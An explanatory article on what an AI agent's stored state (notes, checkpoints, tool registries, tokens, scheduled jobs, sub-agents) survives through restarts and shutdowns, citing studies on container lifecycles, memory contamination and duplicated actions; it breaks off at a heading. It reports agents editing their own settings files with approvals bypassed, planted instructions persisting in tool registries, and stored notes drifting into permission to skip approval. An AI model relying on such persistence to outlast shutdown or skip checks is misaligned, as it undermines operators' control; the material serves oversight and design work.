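# What survives when an AI agent is restarted, and what that means for shutting it down

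## What an AI agent is made of, and what restarting or stopping it means

An AI agent is a language model and software that lets it use tools over many steps. The model on its own only produces text. The software, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or changing a record, and gives the model the results for the next step.

When an ordinary program misbehaves, its operator usually restarts it. Restarting an agent may not help much, because the running program holds only part of the agent's work. Notes, half-finished tasks, scheduled jobs and access rights can outlast the program and affect what the agent does next time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts episodic agents, which reset after every task, with always-on agents, whose stored state can shape or authorise later actions. An always-on agent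 in this sense need not run around the clock. For an episodic agent, most of the safety argument concerns the current task: if the prompt is clean and the tool calls have permission, the agent behaves well. That argument fails once something the agent stored last month can authorise what it does today.

For example, a purchasing agent at a mid-sized manufacturer might answer supplier mail and place orders, with a human buyer approving any order above a set amount. The agent keeps a notes file with remarks such as "ships late in August". An order database on another server records every purchase. A scheduled job starts the agent at two every morning to reorder parts that are running low. An access token, a string of characters that works like a password, lets the agent place orders in the firm's purchasing system. The agent has also started one sub-agent, a second agent that chases late deliveries,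 and given it some of its own permissions.

### One step of the agent's work

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, the text that the model receives for one step. This consists of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which files and networks the agent may use, some facts about the machine, and then the user's request. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

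A round for the purchasing agent might begin with an email from a supplier offering valves at a reduced price until Friday. The harness adds the email to the context, alongside the instructions and the notes file. The model outputs a request to look up the current stock, and the harness runs the query and adds the result, 35 valves, to the context. The model then outputs a request to order 200 more. The harness sends the order to the purchasing system with the access token attached and records the confirmation number. The model only produces text in a format the harness can act on, and never uses the database or the token directly.

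Between those calls the model retains nothing. Ordinary use reads its weights, the learned parameters, without changing them. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI's interface also lets a request refer back to an earlier response on the server. Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep requests "fully stateless" and to support customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. The provider can reuse computation from the previous call, which reduces the computation needed for the next one but adds no information to it.

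The system as a whole still retains memory, because the harness keeps the record and supplies it again. If the record is deleted, the next call starts from nothing. The work can continue on another machine if that machine has a copy of the record, the same tools and access to the same model.

The harness can resend only as much text as fits in the model's context window, the maximum for one call, and long jobs exceed that limit. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a threshold. One of those items is encrypted, so an operator who opens the saved record cannot read everything the model will receive. Compaction also removes messages, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, notes that these can be recovered only if the system stored them somewhere else.

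An agent whose job outlasts one conversation needs a way to keep information between sessions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that, with long-running agents, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". One remedy is a memory store, a set of files or a database where the agent keeps notes for later sessions to load. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. The purchasing agent's notes file is a small memory store of this type.

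### Where the record sits

Whether a note or a half-finished task survives depends on where the harness put it.

A process is a running program, and whatever it holds in working memory is lost when it ends. A container is an isolated environment in which a process runs with its own files and libraries. The platform creates it from a fixed template called an image. The container filesystem is the set of files visible inside the container. According to *Storage*, a page in the documentation for the container software Docker, new files are stored by default in a writable layer on top of the read-only image, and removing the container deletes that layer. A mounted volume is storage outside the container that appears inside it as an ordinary directory, and it keeps its data after the container is removed. An external database runs as a separate service, often on another machine, and its lifetime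 does not depend on the container's.

A checkpoint is a saved record of a run's progress from which the run can continue. LangGraph, LangChain's widely used open-source framework for building agents, saves one at the end of each step (LangChain, *Checkpointers*). A checkpoint lasts only as long as the storage that holds it. LangChain warns developers that the simplest option keeps checkpoints in working memory, so restarting the process erases them all.

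A volume looks like any other directory from inside the container. A model that writes a note will normally get the same success message whether the file will last for years or be deleted at the next software update. The run's transcript would not show the difference either.

Suppose the purchasing agent's notes file is on a mounted volume, its unsent draft replies are in the container filesystem, and its checkpoints are in the order database. The nightly job is in the firm's scheduler, outside the container. The sub-agent runs in its own container, and the token is in a separate vault. For security, Anthropic keeps tokens outside the environment where the model's code runs. In its earlier design, hostile text could expose the credentials by getting the model to read its own environment, and anyone who had them could start new sessions and delegate work to those sessions.

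### Disposable containers and continuing runs

Designers of container platforms and designers of agent frameworks make opposite assumptions about the running program. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) compares the documentation from both sides. The platform documentation treats a container as disposable. Operators routinely stop and replace it, an update discards its filesystem, and anything worth keeping belongs in a volume. *Pod Lifecycle*, from the documentation for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, treats Pods, which are units of one or more containers, the same way. If a Pod's machine fails, the Pod does not move to another machine but is replaced by a near-identical Pod with a new identifier.

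Agent frameworks are designed to let a run continue after an interruption. They carry conversations over from one request to the next and resume interrupted work from its last checkpoint. A run can also pause for a human decision. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely. If the purchasing agent asks for approval of a large order while the buyer is on holiday, the order can sit in a durable checkpoint for weeks, with no process running, and go ahead when somebody approves it.

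Each side documents only its own layer, so whether a deployed agent meets the requirements of both depends on how its developers combine them. Mastouri and colleagues derive fourteen obligations from the combination. Four concern saved state, and most of the others concern work in progress. How often deployed systems fail to meet these obligations is a separate empirical question.

Anthropic first ran its service in a single container, which held the session (a log of all events), the harness, and the sandbox where the model's code runs. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the three, and the harness now writes each event to a log outside itself as the work proceeds. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log by its session identifier and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which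 can request a new sandbox. Because nothing inside the harness has to survive a crash, the service is more reliable, but killing the harness also does very little to end the session.

Continuing a run can mean repeating part of it. A checkpoint marks the end of a completed step, so a step that was under way when the agent crashed has to run again. LlamaIndex, the maker of another agent framework, tells developers that such a step starts over from the beginning and that its side effects must be safe to repeat. If the purchasing agent crashes after the order has gone out but before the harness has recorded the confirmation, the harness may order the same 200 valves again when it resumes. LangChain recommends idempotency keys, unique labels that let the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. This only works if the purchasing system checks the label.

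### How a platform stops a program

Container platforms stop a program in two stages. They first send a signal called SIGTERM, which asks the program to exit. A program that handles it properly takes on no new work, finishes or saves its current work, and closes. If the program is still running after a grace period, the platform sends SIGKILL, which ends the process immediately without letting it run any shutdown code. Docker's default grace period is 10 seconds for Linux containers and 30 seconds for Windows containers, and Kubernetes's is 30 seconds. Operators can change these defaults, and Docker can be set to wait indefinitely.

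By default, Docker waits ten seconds after SIGTERM before it forcibly kills a process. That is plenty for a web server but often too little for an agent in the middle of a long step. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds after SIGTERM to finish, but as Mastouri and colleagues point out, Docker's default kills the server 170 seconds before that window closes. A run that needs more than ten seconds to finish is therefore cut off partway, even though both products work as documented.

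The software that manages a process may also restart it automatically after it ends. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container after any termination, and if the container keeps failing, the delay before each restart grows from 10 seconds to a maximum of five minutes. Docker does not restart a crashed container by default. If an operator has set a restart policy, Docker applies it after a crash but not after the operator's own kill command, which counts as a deliberate stop.

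### What each operation leaves in place

Engineers use the words for these operations loosely, but the differences between the operations matter more for an agent than for most software. The table gives each word one definition and applies it to the purchasing agent.

| Operation | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | Continues an interrupted run from its checkpoint | All stored state, plus the unfinished order, whose last step runs again |
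| Cancellation | Ends one run or task | The process, ready for the next mail, and all stored state |
| Kill | Ends the process at once, without clean-up | Drafts, notes, database, nightly job, token and sub-agent; perhaps an order that nobody recorded |
| Restart | Ends the process and starts it again in the same container or on the same machine | Everything except working memory |
| Replacement | Discards the container and starts a new one, as an update does | Notes, database, nightly job, token and sub-agent; the drafts are gone |
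| Rollback | Returns persistent state to an earlier saved version | Orders and mail already sent, and any state that the saved version did not cover |
| Clean start | Starts the agent with persistent state emptied or set to a chosen baseline | Past orders and mail, and any job, token or sub-agent that the operator forgot to include |
| Revocation | Withdraws the agent's credentials and permissions | The process, the notes and the nightly job, though new orders now fail |
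| Decommissioning | Permanently removes the agent, its identity, its authority and its remaining state | Effects in the outside world, such as deliveries already on their way |

Products do not always use these terms as the table defines them. A Kubernetes "restart" creates a new container inside the same Pod, so by the table's definitions it is a replacement, although storage that lasts as long as the Pod survives. In LangGraph, a new conversation identifier starts an empty conversation but keeps the long-term store that all conversations share, so it is not a clean start. Sending new input under an old identifier neither clears the saved state nor resumes the interrupted run. If a developer replays a run from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph executes the later steps again, including their calls to outside services, so a developer who meant only to undo a mistake could repeat it.

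Suppose the purchasing agent starts ordering from a supplier that nobody approved, and its operator restarts it. Whether the orders stop depends first on what survived the restart. If the cause is a line in the notes file, the restarted agent will read the same line. The operator may also be relying on tests that the firm ran before deployment, which covered an evaluated configuration, meaning a particular combination of weights, harness, instructions, tools, permissions and stored state. After months of notes and updates, it is unclear whether the restarted agent still matches that configuration. If the operator then shuts the agent down by ending its process, a valid token, a running sub-agent and a job scheduled for two in the morning all remain. The remaining question is how much a shutdown has to reach before no work that the agent began is running, queued or able to start.

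## Which state survives a restart

Persistent state is anything that outlives the run that produced it and can affect what the agent does later. The text of a single prompt doesn't qualify because it disappears when the run ends, even though it strongly affects the agent during the run. A log that no program reads outlives the run, but Ding and colleagues call such state inert because it can't affect the agent's behaviour.

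*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update themselves from experience, uses a slightly wider definition that includes anything someone could reconstruct or reactivate after the event that produced it. For example, a notes file that the operator deleted yesterday has no influence today, but it may still exist in last week's backup, and restoring that backup would bring it back. An operator deciding what to clear should probably use the wider definition.

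Memory, the stored information that the harness retrieves and gives to the model, is one kind of persistent state. Ding and colleagues list several items that people wouldn't usually call memories, such as a half-completed purchase, an API token, a lapsed consent and a calendar trigger that is about to fire. The purchasing agent's token never enters the model's context, and it still works after the operator clears everything labelled "memory" in the product.

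Chen and colleagues write the agent at step *t* as *A*ₜ = (*Θ*ₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ), where *Θ* is the weights, *M* is memory and context, *T* is tools and learned skills, and *W* is workflow, including how work is routed among several agents. The formula has no separate term for credentials or for orders already sent, so the inventory below follows Ding and colleagues, who include both.

### Context, working memory and transcripts

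Besides the context, the running process may hold a queue of incoming mail, an in-memory checkpoint, or an approval that the buyer gave for the current session only. A restart erases any of this that the harness has not saved outside the process.

Text restored to the context after a restart may not have the same effect as before. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and others, which found that the models of the time made poor use of information in the middle of a long input. A resumed agent can therefore have an instruction in its context and still not follow it, and to an observer this looks the same as if the instruction had been lost.

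Coding agents save a transcript of each session so that the user can return to it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what is restored when a session resumes in three of them: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, looked for a counterpart to each in current agents, and found none for 65. Most of those findings rest on reading documentation and source code, but the researchers also tested 25 mechanisms that reading could not settle. Each run began in a fresh container with no internet access. The agent wrote a file, resumed the session and read the file back, and the researchers then inspected what was left in the container. In some runs a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness permits regardless of what a model would choose.

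Resuming a session restored its text but not its live state. For example, a transcript might record that a test server is running in the background, and the resumed model will read this even if the server is no longer running. All three products loaded their saved records without checking where they came from.

Transcripts also keep content that the agent fetches, which the user may not think of as conversation. In all 15 runs, fetched content was still in the transcript after the task ended. A supplier's web page that the purchasing agent opened once could also remain in the transcript, and it would return to the context if someone resumed that session.

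### Notes, vector stores and working files

All three coding agents load memory files at the start of a session. When Li and colleagues had each agent write text to one of these files, the text reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Project-level files load only in their own project, but user-level files load in every project, so a remark that an agent saves to a user-level file during one job can become a standing instruction in an unrelated job.

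Deleting the file does not fully remove such a note. In the tests, a deleted note remained in the session transcript, where the harness had already recorded it. To remove the text, a user also has to delete the transcript and any summary, index or backup that copied it. Li and colleagues found no mechanism that tracks those copies. In Codex, part of a compacted conversation is encrypted, so the user cannot even search that part for the note's text.

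A vector store holds passages of text, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent has a question, the store returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A memory file enters the context at every start, but a passage in a vector store enters only when a query resembles it. An operator who restarts an agent and tries a few ordinary requests may therefore miss a bad passage, which can turn up three weeks later. Old passages also do not disappear automatically. According to a 2026 study by Yadav that Ding and colleagues cite, standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15 to 40 per cent of the time when the underlying facts kept changing.

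Workspace files are the files the agent works on, such as source code, spreadsheets or draft letters. Like the notes, they outlast the container only if they are stored outside it. Some also serve as instructions. Claude Code reads its settings and a file called CLAUDE.md at every start, and it can write to both. With approval checks bypassed, all three agents edited their own settings file in five out of five runs, and Gemini CLI also did so in a more restrictive mode. Li and colleagues did not test whether the products then applied the new settings.

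### Tool registries

A tool registry is a table that links each tool's name to its handler, the code that runs when the model calls the tool. Some harnesses save the registry to disk and reload it at the next start. A change to the registry then survives the restart, even if it appears in neither the notes nor the transcript.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes these leftovers with three functions. *N* maps names to handlers. *T* maps events, such as an error or a finished tool call, to the names they activate. *P* maps a name in one context to the names and contexts it affects next. A leftover persists if (*s*, *c*₂) ∈ *P*(*s*, *c*₁) for some name *s* and two different contexts *c*₁ and *c*₂, which means that a binding made in one context changes what happens in another, although nobody passed data between them.

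An agent might register a tool called "normalize_data" that writes dates with the year first. A second agent that shares the registry might then call the tool expecting the month first. The second agent would get dates in the wrong format, but the log would show a successful call.

How much harm this does in ordinary use is less clear. Wang built a test platform and compared a registry that started fresh for each task with one that kept its names and event handlers, using 2,000 runs for each arrangement. The agents completed 74.7 per cent of tasks with the fresh registry, 74.4 per cent with the retained one, and 74.6 per cent in a third arrangement where effects could also spread across boundaries. Behaviour drifted from the baseline by about 5 per cent on average, but most tasks hardly changed and a few changed a lot. Wang has withdrawn the significance test for this result because the run-level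 data do not reproduce it. The paper also compares standard logs with more detailed ones, but the experiment's design fixed the gap between them in advance, so the comparison isn't evidence of how often standard logs miss a leftover.

Hostile content had much larger effects. Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in 20 models. The contamination rate ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across the models, and fell to zero when Wang removed the name binding. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, planted preferences and instructions still had their full effect ten turns later, while planted personas faded from 90 to 10 per cent. The model corrected the false facts, but two other small models did not.

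Those rates have several limitations. The persistence test on Llama used only ten runs for each result, and the panel includes models as old as GPT-4o. The test also counted turns, so it does not measure survival across a restart. Wang's account of a malicious plugin that persists through restarts of AutoGPT, an open-source agent, reconstructs what the mechanism would allow and does not describe a recorded attack. The mechanism doesn't depend on any of these figures, because a harness that reloads a saved registry will reload whatever is in it.

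### Permissions, triggers and outside effects

A coding agent's permission mode is a setting in the harness that determines which actions need the user's approval. Based on the documentation, Li and colleagues expected resuming a session to restore this setting, but in their tests it did not. Losing the setting is safer if the earlier session ran with approvals switched off, but if the user had tightened the settings for a delicate job, the old conversation could continue under looser ones.

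The service that issued a credential controls whether it still works, so restarting or replacing the agent does not invalidate it. The purchasing agent's token remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the reason for issuing it ended months ago.

Li and colleagues report that a scheduled task also persisted in Claude Code when they resumed a session, but it did not fire. This result may not hold for ordinary use, because they ran the product in headless mode, without its interactive interface. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI offer scheduling only in part or as a non-default feature.

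Some triggers are notes rather than scheduler entries. The purchasing agent might have a note that reads "tell the buyer if valve stock falls below 40". The note survives a restart, but nothing happens unless the model connects it with a stock figure it sees later. Ding and colleagues describe TriggerBench, a test of whether agents act on such stored conditions without a reminder, and report that performance falls severely as the context grows. The two o'clock job avoids this problem because the scheduler starts the agent regardless of what is in its notes.

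Outside effects are the orders, messages and payments the agent has already sent. Ding and colleagues do not count them as the agent's own state, since a supplier's order book does not belong to the agent, but they want each effect to stay linked to the record that authorised it. Outside effects can also influence the agent again. When it next checks how many valves are on order, the total includes the 200 it ordered before the restart.

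Restoring an earlier state does not undo these effects, and it can add to them. After a restore, the model may word its request slightly differently. ACR-Fence, a 2026 paper that Ding and colleagues discuss, reports that the receiving system can then treat the retry as a new request. An idempotency key that the harness computes from the request's text would change with the wording, so it would not mark the retry as a duplicate. The harness has to save the key before it sends the request and reuse it for the retry.

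### Why the weights usually stay the same

Running a model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. To produce text, a server uses the input and the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In training, the system also scores the output, works out how each weight contributed to the score, adjusts the weights and saves the result. A provider that is only serving a model skips these steps. It also usually serves many customers from the same weights, so changing them for one customer would affect the others.

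Chen and colleagues describe the parameters of deployed models as typically fixed. After ten thousand orders, the purchasing agent still runs on the weights it had on its first day, unless the provider has since put a different model behind the same name. If the agent seems to have learned, it is because it has accumulated notes, records and tool changes.

One of three exceptions is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits beside the original ones. In the common low-rank form, known as LoRA, the model computes with *W* + *BA* in place of the original weight matrix *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter this small can be specific to one customer or one agent. It is a separate file, so an operator can remove it and get the original model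 back. A clean start that empties the notes but leaves the adapter in place would keep whatever the adapter had learned.

Reinforcement learning from live use changes the model's weights. The provider scores real sessions, for instance by whether users kept the agent's edits, then trains the model on those scores and deploys the new version. The customer can't remove what the model learned this way, by restarting the agent or by any other means, because the customer controls only the software around the model.

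Test-time training updates weights while the agent is working on its task. Ding and colleagues describe two research systems from 2026 that do this or something close to it. TMEM trains a LoRA adapter during an episode, so the agent can adapt without rereading a long history at every step. PEAM turns memories that have proved useful into adapters, with a separate one for each category of task.

Learning of this kind is hard to undo selectively because no particular entry in a weight matrix corresponds to "Harlan ships late", so an operator can't delete it like a row in a database. The two systems at least confine a bad update to an adapter, which the operator could discard whole. Ding and colleagues found no work in this group that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse only that update.

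### The purchasing agent, row by row

The table applies four operations to the purchasing agent, which keeps its notes on a volume and its drafts in the container. Suppose the firm also keeps the transcripts and a vector store of old supplier mail on the database server, and saves the tool registry to the volume. In the column for resuming, the process has crashed but the container still exists.

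| Carrier | Resume | Restart | Replacement | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and working memory | Harness rebuilds the context from the checkpoint; unsaved mail queue is gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Transcripts | Survive and load | Survive; load only if someone resumes the session | Survive; load only if someone resumes the session | Survive unless the operator clears them |
| Notes and vector store | Survive | Survive | Survive | Empty or at the baseline, if the operator covered both |
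| Draft replies | Survive | Survive | Gone | Gone, or at the baseline |
| Tool registry | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the operator resets it |
| Permission mode and token | Mode may reset; token stays valid | Mode may reset; token stays valid | Mode may reset; token stays valid | Token stays valid until someone revokes it |
| Nightly job | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the operator removes it |
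| Orders and mail already sent | Remain | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, apart from any adapter the operator removes |

Suppose the operator restarts the agent just after it has ordered 200 valves, while messages from eleven suppliers are waiting in its queue. The queue exists only in working memory, so the restart erases it, and the suppliers will get no answer unless the mail server still has their messages marked as unread.

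The transcript of the afternoon's session stays on the database server and has no effect until somebody resumes the session. The notes file goes straight into the next context, including any line in it that caused the trouble. The old supplier mail in the vector store will re-enter the context when a query resembles it, which could be that evening or months later.

The draft replies survive a restart, but a software update discards them along with the container. An operator who tests recovery only by restarting the agent will therefore wrongly conclude that the drafts are safe. The tool registry is stored on the volume, so a new container that looks like a fresh installation still loads the old registry, including any handler that somebody should have removed.

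If the buyer had approved a looser permission mode for the afternoon, the restart may have returned the agent to its default. The token and the nightly job remain, so the agent can still place orders at two in the morning. The supplier still has the order for 200 valves, and the model's weights are unchanged.

A clean start can clear far more state than an ordinary restart, but an operator who reset the notes and forgot the registry would leave the agent with a mix of cleared and retained state that it had never had before.

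### Six questions about each item

Whether an item survives a restart is a separate question from what the agent may do with it. Ding and colleagues represent each item of state as a record *s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩, where *v* is the content, *τ* is the time, and the other six entries are authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes contain the line "Harlan: no approval needed", which the buyer said in March about one urgent order. The notes file stores the content but almost none of the record's other entries.

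Authority is who or what permits the item to influence an action. The buyer had the authority to waive approval for the March order, but may have changed jobs since. Ding and colleagues would let a record influence an action only if the authority behind it is current and has not been revoked. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to store an item from permission to let it affect a decision. The firm may allow the agent to keep the buyer's remark on file without allowing that remark to switch off an approval check in October.

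The remark also applied only to one supplier, one order and perhaps one week. Under Ding and colleagues' rule, a change to stored state may narrow an item's scope but may never widen it without notice. They cite CarMem, an in-car assistant that restricts each stored preference to a declared category. A plain notes file has no such limit, so the agent reads the line about Harlan whenever it reads the file, including when it is ordering something else.

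Mutability concerns whether an item can change, and how quickly it should. The agent should replace "Ships late in August" if Harlan starts delivering on time. It should not be able to change the limit above which the buyer must approve an order. Ding and colleagues complain that most methods for ageing stored information treat every item alike.

An item's provenance is its source, its date and whatever has happened to it since. Agents commonly consolidate their notes, which often discards the source. For example, the agent might tidy its notes at the end of each month and merge ten remarks about Harlan into "trusted supplier, order freely". The merged note is shorter and easier to use, but a reader can't tell that part of it came from one conversation about one order.

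Deleting the line is easy, but recoverability also covers the decisions that followed from it. To find every unapproved order that resulted from the note, the firm would need a record of which notes the agent had loaded when it placed each one. Ding and colleagues want every action to link back to the records behind it, so that people can trace a bad record to a limited list of decisions to repair.

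Actionability describes what kind of thing the item is: evidence, a preference, a policy, a reusable skill, or a commitment that the system will carry out. Many agents store all of these as the same kind of text. The August remark is evidence, and the nightly job is a commitment. The line about Harlan began as permission for one order and now works as a policy. Ding and colleagues discuss a similar drift, in which a user's liking for fast checkout builds up over many sessions until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation. The more directly an item leads to action, the stronger its authority, provenance and means of reversal need to be.

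Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the six questions overlap. For example, it is hard to establish authority without provenance. They coded 435 works by which questions each addressed. Mutability came up most often, in 160 works, and authority least often, in 72. Only 27 works offered any form of rollback. These are counts of research papers, so they don't show how many deployed agents lack the controls.

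The survey also addresses the objection that the low counts may not be a gap, because most of what an agent stores may be disposable. A user can overwrite a wrong preference, and an assistant with a single trusted user may not need elaborate authorisation. Ding and colleagues reply that their argument applies only to state that is both retained and consequential, and that deployed agents often hold such state, including credentials, task records and learned policies.

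The purchasing agent has both kinds of state. The note "ships late in August" doesn't need an audit trail, because the worst outcome is a badly timed order. The note "Harlan: no approval needed" is in the same file and also survives restarts, but it lets the agent spend the firm's money without anyone checking. The agent's software has no field that distinguishes the two notes, so an operator who wants to treat them differently has to read the file.

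## What deployed agents keep, lose and repeat

The purchasing agent keeps its notes through a restart because its developers put them on a volume. Developers can also want an agent to remember something but store it where a restart erases it. Intended persistence is what an agent must retain to work as designed, and actual persistence is what it still has after its process or container ends. The two match for an agent that translates one document at a time and forgets each one. They differ greatly for an agent that holds month-long conversations in working memory, though its users won't see the difference until the first restart.

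Mastouri and colleagues looked for this gap in open-source agents built with LangGraph. They searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found 225,367 projects whose introductory file mentions LangGraph. About 4,345 of these had at least ten stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of interest. Of those, 574 were original Python projects that used LangGraph in their own code and included a Dockerfile, the instructions for building a container image. After reading the deployment files by hand, the researchers removed 82 projects whose containers never ran an agent defined in the project and 59 that bundled several unrelated agents. That left 433 systems, each in a version dated 6 July 2026 or earlier.

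### How the researchers judged a deployment

Mastouri and colleagues derived the fourteen obligations, which they call operational contracts, from pairs of statements in official documentation. In each pair, one statement describes something a LangGraph agent needs, and the other describes a routine platform event that can take it away. A language model extracted 45 candidate pairs, and a script checked that every quotation appeared in the documentation. Two of the researchers reviewed the candidates and rejected 11. Many of the remaining 34 repeated a requirement in different words, and merging the duplicates left fourteen.

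Each contract had a rule for deciding whether it applied to a system and whether the system met it. Some evidence, such as the restart policy in a configuration file, needed little interpretation. Deciding whether an agent was meant to carry state between requests took more judgement. For this, the researchers looked for conversation identifiers, checkpointers, pauses for human input, and code that reloads earlier history. Two of them independently labelled a pilot sample of 148 projects, and their chance-corrected agreement on this question was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

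The researchers marked a system as failing a contract only if its files showed the failure, and recorded no verdict where the files were unclear. Four contracts got no verdicts at all because they could be checked only on a running system. The results for the other ten follow.

| What the deployment has to do | Systems with a verdict | Systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep saved state through a restart | 265 | 99 |
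| Keep saved state through a replacement | 265 | 110 |
| Give every copy of the agent the same state | 19 | 3 |
| Wait for the database before setting it up | 42 | 6 |
| Allow running work enough time to finish on a stop | 8 | 8 |
| Deliver the stop signal to the application | 15 | 3 |
| Save progress during a long run | 9 | 1 |
| Restart the production server after a crash | 7 | 6 |
| Keep a worker running during an update | 8 | 7 |
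| Release sandboxes and billable resources after a kill | 22 | 14 |

Of the systems that need lasting state, 37.4 per cent lose it on a restart and 41.5 per cent lose it on a replacement. The difference is eleven systems that keep their state inside the container. Of the 99 that lose state on a restart, 77 come with no persistent store. The other 22 have one, but the agent doesn't save its state there. This mistake is easy to miss in a review because the deployment contains a database, which may even be on a volume, while the checkpointer is still set to the in-memory option.

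Some agents pause a run to wait for a person's decision. The researchers could determine whether the paused run survives a restart for 56 of these agents, and 23 of them lose it. For example, an order waiting for the buyer's approval would disappear, along with the agent's request for that approval.

Background tasks do worse. Of 61 systems that run agents this way, 54 include no way to resume an interrupted run. Saving more state wouldn't be enough to fix this, because 28 of the 54 already keep their saved state through a restart but have no program that uses it to resume the job.

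The 14 systems in the table's last row rent computing environments or other resources and either release them only in their shutdown code or never release them. SIGKILL ends the agent's process without running that code, so the environment the agent created keeps running and costing money.

These percentages describe public Python projects that use one framework and have at least ten stars. Ten stars is a low threshold, so the sample probably includes many demonstrations that nobody relies on. Companies' private deployments could be better or worse, and agents built with other frameworks would have somewhat different obligations.

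### What happened when the researchers caused the failures

Reading files can mislead, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and restarted, replaced or killed them. They chose the 12 from 102 systems that they could build and run without changing the code, aiming to cover as many contracts as possible. All 12 used the same model through a relay that recorded every request.

To test whether a conversation survived, the researchers replayed an old conversation, triggered the event, and asked a question about something said earlier. They then checked the relay's log to see whether the earlier messages had reached the model, so the result didn't depend on the quality of the model's answer. To interrupt an agent mid-task, they used the relay to delay a model request for up to a minute and interrupted the run during the delay. They repeated each event three times.

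Fourteen of the 16 failures predicted from the files occurred. Seven of the eight contracts predicted to hold did so, and the test of the eighth was inconclusive because only one repetition was valid. A system called IdeaGo kept its progress after a kill, but the interrupted run stayed marked "in progress" and never continued. LambChat resumed an interrupted run within 30 seconds.

Both wrong predictions were about one system, Panaversity. Its configuration doesn't wait for the database or place the agent's state on a volume, so the files suggested two failures. But Panaversity runs an image built elsewhere, and the software inside it retries the database until it responds and stores conversations on its own volume. Mastouri and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds, since a system with unclear files never counts as failing. The two errors on Panaversity overstated failure,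 though, so it is safer to treat the rates as estimates.

The tests covered one to five systems for each contract. They show that these failures happen in practice but give little evidence of how often.

Developers' fixes provide some independent evidence. The researchers found 122 fixes for failures of this kind in 63 projects, and about a third were only partial. For example, 13 of them were meant to let running work finish before a stop. In 11 of those, the agent now begins to wind down, but Docker still kills it after ten seconds.

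### Why a resumed step can act twice

A restart can make an agent repeat work as well as lose it. Suppose that at 14:03:10 the purchasing agent's harness saves a checkpoint in which the buyer has approved 200 valves and the next step is to place the order. At 14:03:12 the harness sends the order, and SIGKILL ends the process before it can save the confirmation number.

A new process loads that checkpoint and places the order again, so the firm now has 400 valves on the way. The checkpoint was intact and the harness followed it correctly, but restoring the agent to its state at 14:03:10 did not undo the first order in the purchasing system.

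Of the 433 LangGraph systems, 87 act on the outside world and also resume or retry work, so they are exposed to this problem. Mastouri and colleagues saw the mechanism in two systems they interrupted. Both resumed after 10 to 221 seconds, and the relay recorded the interrupted step's model call a second time. A third system, a research agent, couldn't resume. When the researchers sent its request again, it repeated every model call it had made before the kill.

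Recording the order as placed before sending it only changes the mistake, because a kill between the two steps leaves the agent believing it placed an order that it never sent. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sequences in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, with a failure between the action and the record each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. Neither sequence is safe, but the rates are this high because the researchers placed every failure at the worst possible moment, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often duplicates will occur.

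Work that the agent had already finished and recorded can run again too. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks, using simple scripted tasks in place of a model and counting their outside effects in a separate ledger. When a LangGraph run paused for a person and then continued, completed tasks didn't repeat. When a run was stopped with SIGKILL and then resumed, they did, even where LangGraph had durably saved the task's result. A developer who tests only the pause would therefore not see the repeats.

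According to its documentation, CrewAI, another agent framework, resumes "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test, it ran a completed task again after a crash. CrewAI had rebuilt its internal state from the beginning, so its own counter showed the number expected if nothing had repeated. The duplicate appeared only in the outside ledger. Likewise, the purchasing agent's saved state might show one order after a restart when the supplier has two.

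A runtime can avoid the problem when it chooses the moment to stop, because it has time for checks that a sudden kill doesn't allow. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, built to save memory on crowded machines, that discards idle sandboxes only between actions. Before discarding a sandbox, the runtime checks that nothing the agent needs exists only in the sandbox's live processes, and it commits a record of the completed action. If any check fails, it keeps the sandbox. Otherwise, a new sandbox later continues from that record without repeating the action.

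### How a request identifier prevents the duplicate

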